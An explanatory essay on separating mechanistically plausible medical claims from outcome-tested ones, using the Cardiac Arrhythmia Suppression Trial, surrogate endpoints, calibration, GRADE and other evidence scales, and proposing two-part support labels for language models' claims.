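# Teaching language models to tell plausible claims from tested ones

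## The difference between a plausible claim and a tested one

A claim that a treatment works can rest on an explanation of how it should work, or on records of what happened to the people who received it. Medical researchers have spent decades learning to distinguish the two, because some treatments with convincing explanations turned out to harm patients. Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce fluent text about both, often without making clear which kind of support a claim has. Work on this problem takes most of its concepts from evidence-based medicine, which bases treatment decisions on systematic research, and from the statistics of forecasting.

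### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A late-1980s trial of heart drugs shows the distinction. Many people who survive a heart attack go on to have extra heartbeats, which start too early in the heart's lower chambers. These beats often cause no symptoms, but they predict death. Bigger, Weld and Rolnitzky (1982), in *Which postinfarction ventricular arrhythmias should be treated?*, analysed 24-hour heart recordings from 430 survivors and followed the patients for at least a year. About a quarter had ten or more extra beats an hour, and they were 2.6 times as likely to die within the year as the others. Drugs could control about 90% of these arrhythmias, but the three researchers noted that no definitive trial had yet shown that controlling them would save lives.

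Many doctors prescribed the drugs anyway. They reasoned that since extra beats mean a higher risk of sudden death and the drugs suppress extra beats, the drugs should lower the risk, as Mike Lauer of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) later explained in NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018). Lauer recalls that many doctors thought the drugs so obviously worked that a trial would be unethical. By April 1989, more than 200,000 Americans were taking encainide or flecainide for various rhythm problems, according to manufacturers' estimates that the cardiologist Maloney (1989) cited in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*.

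The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this reasoning. It enrolled people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and who had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. Each patient first tried the drugs openly while doctors looked for one that suppressed the extra beats. According to the *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients entered this phase. Doctors found a drug that worked for 1,727 of them (75%), and the investigators randomly assigned those patients to continue on an active drug or take a placebo. Since a drug could suppress the extra beats of everyone in the comparison, those who stayed on a drug should have benefited if suppression saved lives.

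Encainide and flecainide more than doubled the death rate. Maloney wrote that the independent board monitoring the trial was surprised, and the investigators stopped both drugs in April 1989. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) published the final count in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, and Journal Watch (1991) summarized the totals.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
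|---|---|---|
| **1989 report: patients** | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| Arrhythmic deaths and nonfatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| **1991 report: patients** | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from any cause | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |

The 1989 figures amount to about 46 extra deaths for every 1,000 patients treated for an average of ten months. The relative risk of death was 2.5, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of values compatible with the data) of 1.6 to 4.5. The trial's third drug, moricizine, went on to a second stage. The investigators stopped that stage early too, after an excess of cardiac deaths in the first two weeks of treatment, as they reported in *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*.

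Later accounts disagree about the size of the trial. *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* (Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, 2013) gives 1,827 randomised patients, and Lauer's article gives "over 2,000". The original figure is 1,727, with 1,455 in the comparison of encainide and flecainide with placebo and 272 in the moricizine comparison. The 1991 report covers only the first comparison and includes 1,498 patients. This is 43 more than in 1989, probably because the earlier report used data from 30 March, some weeks before the drugs were stopped.

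A different type of drug produced a similar result. Lane and Tinker (2017), in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, describe a later trial of d-sotalol, which acts on a different channel in heart cells. That trial also stopped early, with 5.0% of treated patients dead compared with 3.1% on placebo. Researchers still dispute how far the CAST result applies beyond patients with a recent heart attack, as Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026) show in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*.

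### Mechanisms, outcomes and trials

A mechanism is the chain of causes by which an intervention is supposed to produce its effect. Antiarrhythmic drugs were supposed to travel from the gut through the bloodstream to the heart cells, where they would change the heart's electrical activity and so reduce extra beats. Fewer extra beats were then supposed to mean fewer sudden deaths. Howick and colleagues use the term "mechanistic reasoning" for inferences like this, which go from what people think they know about mechanisms to a conclusion about patients. A claim is mechanistically plausible if it follows from an accepted or reasonable account of a mechanism, whether or not anyone has tested the outcome. The claim that flecainide would save lives was plausible in this sense. Most of the account behind it was correct, but reducing extra beats did not reduce sudden deaths.

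Outcome data measure the result the claim is about, in the kind of subject it is about. Here that means deaths among heart attack survivors who did and did not take the drugs. A count of extra beats is a surrogate outcome, a measurement that stands in for the outcome people care about. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Glossary* (2016) defines that outcome by how a person "feels, functions or survives", and treats any other measurement as at best a substitute.

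Some substitutes are good. Lowering blood pressure reliably goes with fewer strokes, and regulators approve drugs on that basis. But a measurement can predict who will die and still be useless for predicting whether a drug will save them. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016) gives CAST as an example. Patients with more extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, but that didn't mean a drug that reduced the extra beats would also reduce the deaths, because a drug can affect the body in several ways at once. To count as validated, a surrogate generally needs a clear mechanism and, in most cases, several randomised trials in which the effect on the surrogate predicted the effect on the real outcome, so relying on a surrogate still depends on outcome data collected earlier.

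In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment and who gets the comparison. With enough patients, the two groups will be similar in age, heart damage and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. A large difference in deaths is then hard to attribute to anything but the treatment. CAST shows why the comparison group matters. At the time, about 8 to 15% of people who recovered from a heart attack died within a year. A doctor who saw 7.7% of patients on flecainide die in ten months would have noticed nothing unusual, because the harm was visible only in comparison with the 3.0% who died on placebo.

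A single trial can still mislead, through bad luck or an unusual set of patients, and a reader choosing among several trials can pick the ones that support a preferred conclusion. A systematic review is meant to prevent this. It gathers the evidence that fits criteria fixed beforehand to answer a specific question, using explicit methods written down in a protocol. This definition comes from Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues (2024), in *Chapter I* of the handbook of Cochrane, an international network that produces such reviews. Cochrane's reviews of treatments rely mainly on randomised trials but include other studies where trials are unlikely to have the answer, for example on rare side effects.

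### Truth, confidence, strength and kind

Four properties of a claim are easy to confuse: whether it is true, how confident the speaker is, how strong the evidence is, and what kind of evidence supports it.

Truth depends only on the world. For example, the claim that encainide and flecainide raise the death rate among heart attack survivors with frequent extra beats was as true in 1986 as in 1989, but in 1986 nobody had tested it. Anyone who asserted it then would have been right but would have had very little evidence.

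A well-supported claim can also turn out to be false. Howick and colleagues take an example from the philosopher John Worrall. Benoxaprofen, an arthritis drug, proved effective in trials on people aged 18 to 65, but when doctors began to prescribe it routinely, it killed a significant number of elderly patients. The trials may have been accurate about the people in them, but doctors acted on the broader claim that the drug was suitable for arthritis patients in general, which was false. That claim still had better support when the drug was launched than the case for flecainide ever had.

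Confidence is how sure a speaker is that a claim is true. For a language model, it is the probability the model gives, in words or numbers, that its answer is correct. The doctors who called a trial of antiarrhythmics unethical were very confident, but they had little evidence about the drugs' effect on deaths.

Strength is a property of the whole body of studies. Reviewers speak of the certainty of evidence, meaning how far the studies justify confidence in an estimated effect, and usually grade it high, moderate, low or very low. The kind of evidence does not by itself determine this strength, even though trials are often placed at the top and mechanisms at the bottom. Before CAST, the same institute ran a pilot study that compared antiarrhythmic drugs with placebo in about 500 patients. This was the right kind of study to measure an effect on deaths, but it was far too small. The data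 of Bigger and colleagues were good evidence that extra beats predict death but weak evidence that suppressing them would help. Mechanistic knowledge can also be strong evidence. The FDA-NIH group allows that a measurement may serve as a validated surrogate even without extensive clinical evidence if it lies directly in the path of a disease or is the disease itself.

Suppose an assistant writes that a drug "probably" prevents heart attacks. It might be expressing its own confidence, repeating a reviewer's grade of "moderate", or guessing from how the drug works. A reader can't tell which, and each would call for a different next step.

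### What calibration measures and what it leaves out

Most research on whether models express uncertainty honestly has looked at confidence, and the usual standard is calibration. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often its claims turn out to be true. For example, about 70% of the claims it gives a 70% probability should be true.

The Brier score puts a number on this. For each claim, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the claim was true or 0 if it was false, and square the result. The score is the average over all claims, and lower is better. A true claim stated at 90% scores 0.01, and a false one stated at 90% scores 0.81. Here are three ways a model might answer the same twenty questions, with 14 of its answers true each time:

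| Stated probability | Answers that were true | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% for all twenty | 14 of 20 | 0.27 |
| 70% for all twenty | 14 of 20 | 0.21 |
| 90% for ten, 50% for the other ten | 9 of 10, and 5 of 10 | 0.17 |

The model in the top row is overconfident. The other two are perfectly calibrated, but the one in the bottom row scores better because it can distinguish its more reliable answers from its less reliable ones. The score also rewards honesty. If a claim has a true probability *p* and the model states *q*, the expected score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The model can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

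The formula for calibration doesn't include the evidence behind a claim. A model could give each of 100 medical claims an 80% chance of being true and be perfectly calibrated because 80 of them are. Suppose 50 of the claims rest on randomised trials, and 48 of those are true, while the other 50 rest on mechanism alone, and 32 of those are true. A reader who relies on the model's estimate for a claim in the second group will think it has an 80% chance of being true when the chance is 64%, and can't detect the error from the model's answer. The model also stays calibrated only if users ask about both groups equally often.

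A more discriminating model would state 96% for the trial-backed claims and 64% for the rest. That helps, but 64% could still mean either that several trials disagree or that there is a good explanation but no trial. If trials disagree, a doctor might look at which patients benefited, but if there is no trial, the sensible course may be to run one.

Even plain calibration has been difficult for language models. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) cites earlier studies which found that the certainty models state is weakly calibrated and often fails to track whether an answer is correct. Those studies predate the leading models of late 2026, so they are a poor guide to the newest models' calibration.

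### Why language models are prone to the confusion

A language model learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous quantity of text. In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue that it picks up patterns of explanation from this text, such as following "because" with a reason. They borrow the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's distinction between the context of discovery, where people think up hypotheses, and the context of justification, where they test them. In their view, language models do only the first unless someone connects them to other systems that can do the testing. Their broader thesis, that the models only appear to reason, is contested. But even a flawless reasoner with only text to go on would have to learn from that text which explanations somebody had tested.

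The text that models learn from seems very likely to contain far more explanations of how drugs are supposed to work than trial results. Textbooks, lectures, advertisements and patient leaflets can all repeat an explanation easily, while CAST needed 27 clinical centres and nearly two years of enrolment and follow-up to produce one finding about two drugs. The imbalance is an inference from how people write about medicine, and Floridi and colleagues do not offer a count.

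The wording of an explanation also does little to show whether it has been tested. Trials of many drugs support the claim "This drug lowers blood pressure, and high blood pressure leads to strokes, so the drug will prevent strokes." The claim "This drug suppresses extra heartbeats, and extra heartbeats lead to sudden death, so the drug will prevent sudden death" is worded the same way and sounds as sensible, but acting on it killed people. A model that has learned what a good medical explanation looks like will produce one as easily as the other.

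Explanations are also easy to find after the fact. Echt and colleagues reported that the mechanism behind the extra deaths was unknown. Cardiologists have since proposed several, and Lane and Tinker describe a leading one, that the drugs slow the electrical signal through the heart, which makes it easier for the signal to circle back and set off a dangerous rhythm. This may well be right, but a well-read person or language model can now explain coherently why flecainide should prevent sudden death and also why it should cause it. Either explanation is hard for readers to resist. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* cites an earlier finding that a model's explanations can leave people more confident in an answer than the model's internal estimate warrants.

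## Choosing labels for the kind and strength of support

A support label gives the kind and strength of the support behind a claim. Several organisations already grade evidence, and anyone labelling a language model's claims could borrow one of their scales. But most of these scales combine kind and strength in a single grade, and some also include a judgement about what to do.

### GRADE, step by step

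GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is the best-known system in medicine for grading evidence. Reviewers grade the evidence for each outcome separately, using four levels of certainty from high to very low. The evidence that a drug prevents deaths may therefore get a different grade from the evidence that it causes nausea.

Randomised trials start at high. Observational studies, in which researchers compare people who did and did not get a treatment without deciding who gets it, start at low. Reviewers then look for five problems:

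- risk of bias, meaning flaws in how researchers designed or ran the studies;
- inconsistency, where studies disagree and nobody can explain why;
- indirectness, where the patients, treatments or outcomes in the studies differ from those in the question;
- imprecision, where there are too few patients or events to pin down the effect;
- publication bias, where studies with unwelcome results are probably missing. A set of small studies paid for by industry should raise suspicion.

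A serious problem usually lowers the rating by one level and a very serious one by two. Clarity Research's *Core GRADE*, a page that answers users' questions, allows a drop of three levels for imprecision when there are so few events that any effect at all is in doubt. Evidence from well-conducted observational studies can also move up a level or two if the effect is large, because hidden differences between the groups are then less likely to explain all of it.

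Doctors expected hormone therapy after the menopause to prevent heart disease, for example, because oestrogen improves blood lipids and widens blood vessels. Observational studies seemed to support this. *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning* (Howick, 2011) describes one that compared 2,656 women who took oestrogen with 3,437 who did not, over ten years or more. The women on oestrogen had lower death rates from all causes except cancer. A GRADE user would initially rate this evidence low. But researchers noticed that women who did not take hormones were also more likely to die by homicide. Hormones can hardly explain that, so the groups must have differed in other ways, and the rating should drop to very low.

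The Women's Health Initiative, a US trial, then randomly assigned 16,608 healthy women aged 50 to 79 to oestrogen plus progestin or to placebo. *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Rossouw, Anderson and colleagues, 2002) reports that over about five years, 164 of 8,506 women on hormones developed coronary heart disease, compared with 122 of 8,102 on placebo. The rate was 1.29 times as high on hormones, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.02 to 1.63. That is about 4 extra cases per 1,000 women, with an interval from almost none to about 9.

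Suppose the claim is that the hormones cause an important amount of heart disease in women like these, and that 3 extra cases per 1,000 is the smallest number that matters to patients. A reviewer might grade it like this:

| Step | Judgement | Grade so far |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | Randomised trial | High |
| Risk of bias | About 40% of women stopped taking their pills, but the doctors who classified heart events did not know who was on hormones | High |
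| Inconsistency | One large trial, so no conflict between results | High |
| Indirectness | Same kind of women, treatment and outcome as in the claim | High |
| Imprecision | The interval runs from below 3 extra cases to well above 3 | Moderate |
| Publication bias | Large, publicly funded trial that was certain to be published | Moderate |

The imprecision step depends on what the reviewer is rating. Under *Core GRADE 2* (2025), part of a shorter version of the system, reviewers rating an important effect lower the grade if the interval crosses the smallest important difference. If the claim were only that hormones cause some extra heart disease, the threshold would be zero, the interval would not cross it, and the grade would stay high. If the claim were about important harm to women in their fifties, it would lose another level for indirectness, since about two-thirds of the participants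 were 60 or older. The same trial can give high, moderate or low certainty depending on how the claim is worded, so each label has to be attached to one exact claim.

### Three other scales

GRADE has no starting level for mechanisms, but the Oxford levels do. The table in the Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine's *The Oxford 2011 Levels of Evidence* (2011) ranks types of evidence from 1 to 5. For the benefits of a treatment, the levels are:

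1. a systematic review of randomised trials, or of trials in which a single patient switches between treatments in random order;
2. a randomised trial, or an observational study with a dramatic effect;
3. a non-randomised study that follows a treated and an untreated group;
4. weaker designs, such as a series of cases without a comparison group;
5. mechanism-based reasoning.

Mechanism-based reasoning is therefore the lowest level on the scale. Users can move evidence down for problems similar to those GRADE considers, or up for a large effect. Howick, Chalmers and colleagues (2011), in *The 2011 Oxford CEBM Evidence Levels of Evidence (Introductory Document)*, point out two differences from GRADE: the levels do not lead to recommendations, and people can use them when no systematic review exists. These differences make the levels quick to use. But a level mainly describes study design, so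 a small, careless trial starts at the same level as a large, careful one.

The US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that advises doctors on screening and prevention, grades its recommendations with letters. Each letter combines the panel's certainty with its estimate of the net benefit (the benefits minus the harms).

| Grade | Judgement | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| A | High certainty of a substantial net benefit | Offer |
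| B | High certainty of a moderate net benefit, or moderate certainty of a moderate to substantial one | Offer |
| C | At least moderate certainty of a small net benefit | Offer to selected patients |
| D | Moderate or high certainty of no net benefit, or of net harm | Discourage |
| I | Not enough evidence to judge | None |

The difference between a D grade and an I grade is useful for labelling. In 2022 the Task Force gave a D to combined hormone therapy for preventing chronic disease, because trials had tested it and the harms cancelled out the benefits. An I means that nobody can yet tell whether the benefits outweigh the harms. However, the Task Force gives the same I whether studies are lacking, poor or conflicting, and a reader may well want to know which.

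Outside medicine, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, uses two scales. Its authors rate their confidence in a finding from very low to very high, based on how good the evidence is and how far it agrees. Where they can estimate a probability, they also give a likelihood. "Likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. They normally give a likelihood only when confidence is high or very high. The panel's 2021 report called it virtually certain that hot extremes have become more frequent across most land regions since the 1950s, and stated with high confidence that human-caused climate change is the main driver of this change.

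The IPCC's terms can confuse people who work on language models, because its "likelihood" is close to what machine-learning researchers call a model's confidence, while its "confidence" is close to GRADE's certainty of evidence. The panel has shown that authors can report confidence and likelihood separately across thousands of pages, but neither scale records the kind of evidence.

### Should mechanism come last?

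Howick, who helped write the Oxford levels, thinks doctors are right to be wary of mechanisms but GRADE is wrong to leave them out. In Howick's view, even a true description of a mechanism is evidence that a treatment works only when it is part of a chain of inference that runs from the treatment, through every relevant mechanism, to something patients care about.

Such chains break easily. Every swallowed drug passes through human metabolism, and one commercial chart of that system came with 49 explanatory notes, some of them marking a step as unknown. Even a well-known mechanism may respond to a drug in an unexpected way. Howick cites a list of 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they are supposed to treat.

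Howick therefore sets two conditions. Researchers must have identified the mechanisms that link the treatment to the outcome and established how they behave when someone intervenes. The reasoning must also account for the body's complexity and the fact that mechanisms work only with some probability. Howick thinks radiotherapy for large goitres meets both conditions. A large goitre presses on the airway, good studies show that radiotherapy shrinks goitres safely, and a less obstructed airway makes breathing easier. When a 2008 trial of drug-boosted radiotherapy found that breathing improved, Howick questioned whether running it had been ethical, given how little doubt there was. But doctors did not have to rely on the mechanism alone, because Huysmans, Hermus and colleagues had already measured breathing after radiotherapy in *Large, Compressive Goiters Treated with Radioiodine* (1994).

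Some philosophers want to give mechanisms a much larger role. Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, proposed that establishing a cause takes both evidence of a mechanism and evidence that the cause makes a difference to the effect, as a trial might show. Places with more storks have more births, but no plausible mechanism connects them, so the correlation is probably spurious. Russo and Williamson also appeal to history, noting that doctors were slow to accept that smoking causes lung cancer, or that hand-washing prevents fever after childbirth, until somebody could explain the mechanism.

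Howick draws the opposite lesson from these cases, because people died while doctors waited for an explanation. Patients also took aspirin for pain for about a century before anyone knew how it worked, and how general anaesthesia works is still not well understood.

Williamson's best reply is that the thesis has been misread. It requires evidence that some suitable mechanism exists, and a trial can itself provide that. Howick answers that this is circular unless the trial provides evidence about the mechanism beyond the effect itself. Phyllis Illari argues in *Mechanistic evidence* that the thesis has several meanings, and that two weaker versions are right and the stronger ones wrong. The weaker reading avoids the aspirin problem but requires less of reviewers, who have nothing further to look for if a good trial is already enough evidence that a mechanism exists.

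A group of researchers has nevertheless used the thesis to build a practical programme called EBM+, where the plus stands for mechanisms. Parkkinen, Wallmann and colleagues, in *Evaluating Evidence of Mechanisms in Medicine*, provide checklists and GRADE-style tables for assessing mechanisms alongside trials. The group's strongest argument is that evidence of correlation and evidence of mechanism make up for each other's weaknesses. Clarke, Gillies and colleagues (2014), in *Mechanisms and the Evidence Hierarchy*, compare the combination to reinforced concrete, in which the concrete resists compression and the steel resists tension. A correlation may have a hidden cause, which is less likely when a mechanism is known. An unknown mechanism may cancel out the known one, but a correlation shows the overall effect.

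Auker-Howlett and Wilde (2019), in *Reinforced reasoning in medicine*, use this idea against the philosopher Miriam Solomon, who holds that mechanisms help researchers think of treatments but provide no evidence that they work. Their example is interferon for hepatitis C. Ordinary interferon leaves the body so fast that patients on three doses a week spend two days without a useful amount of it, while the virus multiplies rapidly. Attaching a polymer keeps the drug in the body longer. Auker-Howlett and Wilde argue that this knowledge, combined with evidence of a correlation, helped justify switching to the new form. The argument is convincing for clearing the virus from the blood, which the studies they describe measured, but it doesn't show that adding a mechanism can replace data on liver cancer or death.

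Berg, Durrer and colleagues (2025) say in *The state of mechanistic research in the evidence-based medicine era* that the usual ranking of studies reflects how useful they are for treating patients, not their scientific worth. To judge a claim about a mechanism, they would look at whether several methods with unrelated weaknesses give the same answer. On this view, a physiology experiment can be excellent evidence about physiology but poor evidence about whom to treat.

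### What CAST shows

Everyone in this debate claims support from CAST, the trial in which drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats increased deaths. Howick argues that doctors relied on an incomplete mechanism. Parkkinen and colleagues reply that doctors paid too little attention to mechanisms, since there was little reason to think that fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths. Sung and Holman (2023) compare these readings in *Against Evidential Pluralism in Pharmaceutical Regulation* and conclude that once the result of a case is known, all parties can make it fit their view.

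Bennett Holman has a third reading, which mainly blames money. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) summarises his account. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the manufacturers organised a conference to decide whether trials had to measure deaths or could measure extra heartbeats instead. Most of the speakers favoured the industry's position, and the agency accepted extra heartbeats even though some of its staff doubted that this was enough. Companies then published one favourable study several times, paid sympathetic cardiologists to give seminars, and ran "seeding trials" to get doctors used to prescribing the drugs.

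Holman also argues that the mechanism looked better before the trial than Howick allows. Researchers had found that extra beats were still linked to deaths after accounting for heart damage. Some patients had died while wearing heart recorders, and the recordings showed extra beats setting off a fatal rhythm. Howick's two conditions might not have stopped anyone at the time, even though the reasoning is easy to fault now. After CAST discredited encainide and flecainide, sales of mexiletine, a related drug that was not in the trial, rose by 45% in a year. Doctors who were really reasoning from mechanisms should have become more cautious about it.

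This is good evidence that marketing drove prescriptions. But the companies still needed an argument that doctors would believe, and a plausible mechanism with a convenient surrogate gave them one. If the FDA had insisted on data about deaths, the companies would have had much less to base their marketing on. Sung and Holman say that Howick has since accepted the point about industry influence and built on it. They themselves favour firm rules for drug approval because companies can exploit flexible judgements more easily. So Holman's history weakens CAST as a lesson about how doctors reason, but gives regulators another reason to ask for outcome data.

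### Carrying results to new patients

Even people who rank evidence about mechanisms last use it to decide which patients a trial's results apply to. Trials sometimes exclude up to 90% of potentially eligible patients, so doctors often treat people unlike those studied. Two prominent advocates of evidence-based medicine, Gordon Guyatt and Paul Glasziou, gave Howick and colleagues an example. If a trial excluded everyone over 60, the treatment will probably still work for someone aged 61, because the relevant mechanisms change slowly with age, but it may not work for someone aged 90. A GRADE user who lowers a grade for indirectness is often making this kind of judgement.

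The philosopher Daniel Steel described a problem he called the extrapolator's circle. To know that a mechanism works the same way in a new group, researchers must know how it works in that group, and then they hardly need the original study. Steel's solution is to compare only the stages where the groups are most likely to differ. For example, aflatoxin, a poison made by moulds, is much more likely to cause cancer in rats than in mice. Mice, rats and humans all process it similarly at first, but mice are then far better than rats or humans at making it harmless, so rats are the better guide to humans.

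Howick and colleagues raise four objections:

- Researchers rarely know all the relevant mechanisms, so they may compare the wrong stages.
- Laboratory findings have to be extrapolated too. In the laboratory, the herbal remedy St John's wort activates enzymes that break down many steroids, but in a clinical study it did not lower levels of the steroids measured.
- The same drug can have opposite effects in different people.
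- The circle comes back, because Steel needs human studies to show that humans resemble rats, and those studies make the rat study redundant.

The last objection seems too strong. Howick and colleagues themselves note that some of the human evidence came from blood samples in a laboratory and had nothing to do with who developed cancer, so the rats supplied information that the human samples could not. The other three objections are harder to answer and apply to any claim that a treatment will work in a new group.

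Mechanisms are more dependable for warning that a result may not apply to new patients than for showing that it will. Aspirin helps people whose stroke came from a blocked artery but may harm those whose stroke came from a burst one, and a scan can tell them apart. The arthritis drug benoxaprofen killed elderly patients after successful trials in younger adults. The liver breaks the drug down, and frail old people have weaker livers, so doctors could have foreseen the danger. This suggests that labels should lower the strength of a claim about new patients when a mechanism is known to differ, and should rarely leave it as high as it was for the people in the trial just because the mechanisms appear similar.

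### A label in two parts

The two camps disagree about how much a mechanism should count, but they needn't disagree about what evidence exists. A label that keeps these matters apart can serve both. Its first part is the most direct kind of evidence available for the exact claim, whatever that evidence showed:

| Kind of support | What researchers have |
|---|---|
| Mechanism only | An account of how the treatment should work |
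| Animal or laboratory | Effects in animals, cells or tissue |
| Surrogate outcome | Effects in people on a stand-in measurement, even if a randomised trial measured them |
| Observational outcome | The outcome itself, in people whose treatment researchers did not assign |
| Trial outcome | The outcome itself, in a randomised trial |

The second part of the label is the strength of support, given as one of GRADE's four levels and a word for the result: "never tested", "supported", "failed" or "unsettled". Any claim whose support is one of the top three kinds in the table is "never tested", because nobody has measured the outcome. A claim is "failed" only if the confidence interval rules out a benefit large enough to matter. If a trial is too small to rule that out, the claim remains "unsettled".

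A strength grade can mislead if it is given without the result. "High" could mean that a treatment certainly works or that it certainly doesn't, and "very low" could mean that there are several bad studies or none. Strength is how sure we can be of the result if researchers have tested the claim, or how far the indirect evidence justifies belief in the outcome if they haven't.

A strict GRADE user can give untested claims very low strength as a matter of course. Howick could give a higher one when the two conditions are met, and an EBM+ supporter could raise the strength when a mechanism and a trial agree. All three would still fill in the kind of support the same way. Here is the scheme applied to five claims:

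| Claim | Kind | Result | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin soon after a stroke from a blocked artery reduces death and disability | Trial outcome | Supported | High |
| Oestrogen plus progestin prevents coronary heart disease in healthy women aged 50 to 79 | Trial outcome | Failed | High |
| Putting babies to sleep on their stomachs makes sudden death less likely | Observational outcome | Failed | Moderate |
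| Flecainide prevents deaths among heart attack survivors with frequent extra beats (as of 1982) | Surrogate outcome | Never tested | Very low |
| Aducanumab slows mental decline in early Alzheimer's disease | Trial outcome | Disputed | Disputed |

The aspirin claim rests on trials with about 40,000 patients in total. The hormone claim gets a high grade here, although a different claim based on the same trial got only a moderate one above. The trial leaves some doubt about whether the harm is large, but almost none about whether there is a useful benefit.

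In the 1950s, the advice to put babies to sleep on their stomachs would have been labeled "mechanism only, never tested", because it came from the worry that babies on their backs would choke on vomit. Observational studies later found that babies who slept on their stomachs were several times as likely to die suddenly. Observational evidence starts with a rating of "low", and the large effect raises it. Some graders would raise it to "high", because deaths fell sharply after campaigns told parents to put babies on their backs.

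The flecainide claim has a date because CAST later tested it. In 1982 the drug was known to suppress extra beats, and a strict grader would have rated that "very low" as evidence about deaths. A grader who trusted the mechanism would have rated it higher. After CAST, both would write "trial outcome, failed, high".

Competent people disagree about aducanumab, a drug that clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. As Sung and Holman recount, its manufacturer, Biogen, ran two identical trials with nearly 3,300 patients and stopped both early because an interim analysis found no sign that they would succeed. A later analysis showed a benefit at the high dose in one trial and none in the other. Biogen argued that a few patients who declined unusually fast had skewed the results of the negative trial, and pointed to an earlier study in which patients who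 lost more amyloid also did better on some tests. The FDA's advisers recommended rejection, with no votes in favour and one abstention. The FDA approved the drug in June 2021, under a procedure that accepts a surrogate measure if it is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit.

A traditional grader would write "trial outcome, unsettled, very low" because the trials conflict and stopped early, and nobody had planned the favourable analyses in advance. A grader who gives weight to the mechanism could write "trial outcome, supported, low" or even "moderate". Sung and Holman think EBM+ supporters should have welcomed the approval, though they accept that some may not. Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024 and ended the follow-up trial that was meant to settle the matter. Although the label can't resolve this dispute, it shows that both graders agree that trials measured the outcome and differ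 on how to read the results.

### How far human graders agree

Disagreement is also common in less controversial cases. In *Systems for grading the quality of evidence and the strength of recommendations II*, Atkins, Briss and colleagues (2005) tested an early version of GRADE by having seventeen people independently grade the evidence on twelve questions. Agreement ranged from 0 to 0.82 depending on the question, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The graders easily settled most of their differences by discussing them.

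Training and explicit steps make raters much more consistent. In *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence of quantitative evidence syntheses*, Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013) asked 10 students and 15 members of the GRADE working group to grade the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with GRADE. Reliability for two raters rose from 0.31 to 0.66 among the students and from 0.27 to 0.72 among the working group. The experts' overall impressions were no more consistent than the students', and nearly all of the improvement came from following the steps.

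Both studies measured agreement on strength. Graders should find it easier to agree on the kind of support, since this depends mostly on what a study measured and how patients came to receive their treatment. Some cases will still be awkward. For example, one grader might treat a breathing test as the outcome, while another treats it as a surrogate for how patients feel. Anyone using these labels to judge a language model should have at least two people label each claim independently, and report agreement on kind and strength separately.

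## Estimating how often plausible claims survive testing

Medical records give a rough estimate of how often claims labelled "mechanism only, never tested" turn out to be true. About 10% of the drug programmes that reach human trials end in an approved drug. Slightly more than half of the new treatments tested in publicly funded randomised trials do better than the established treatment, usually by a small margin. Language models' own predictions from mechanisms have a shorter and less encouraging record.

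### New treatments against established ones

Counting successes in medical journals would give too high a figure, because researchers are more likely to publish a trial when they like the result. In *New treatments compared to established treatments in randomized trials*, Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues (2012) avoided this problem by using only sets of consecutive trials registered by the time they began, and counting every trial in each set, published or not. Four sets qualified, with a total of 743 trials and 297,744 patients. Two sets covered cancer, one neurological disorders and one a mixture of diseases. Public bodies funded all the trials.

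On average, the new treatments reduced the main outcome each trial was trying to prevent by about 9% (a ratio of 0.91, with a 99% confidence interval of 0.88 to 0.95). They reduced the death rate by about 5% (0.95, with an interval of 0.92 to 0.98). If 200 of 1,000 patients on an established treatment died, about 190 would die on a typical new one. Individual results varied widely and almost symmetrically around a point close to no difference, so slightly more than half of the new treatments did better than the established ones, but few were substantially better. The success rate did not change noticeably over half a century.

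These figures are slightly biased towards the new treatments. When a trial compared several new treatments with an established one, Djulbegovic and colleagues used the comparison that looked best for the new treatment, although including every comparison made little difference. "Better" also includes treatments that were ahead by a trivial amount. The starting probability for a claim that a new treatment is better by enough to matter to patients should be well below 50%.

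The nearly even split also depends on which treatments researchers choose to test. Doctors may ethically randomise patients only if they are unsure which treatment is better, so treatments that seem clearly better or worse rarely get into a trial. Djulbegovic and colleagues had predicted a roughly even split for this reason. Their figure applies to treatments that experts already considered serious competitors to the existing one, not to an idea that a chatbot has just put together from a textbook.

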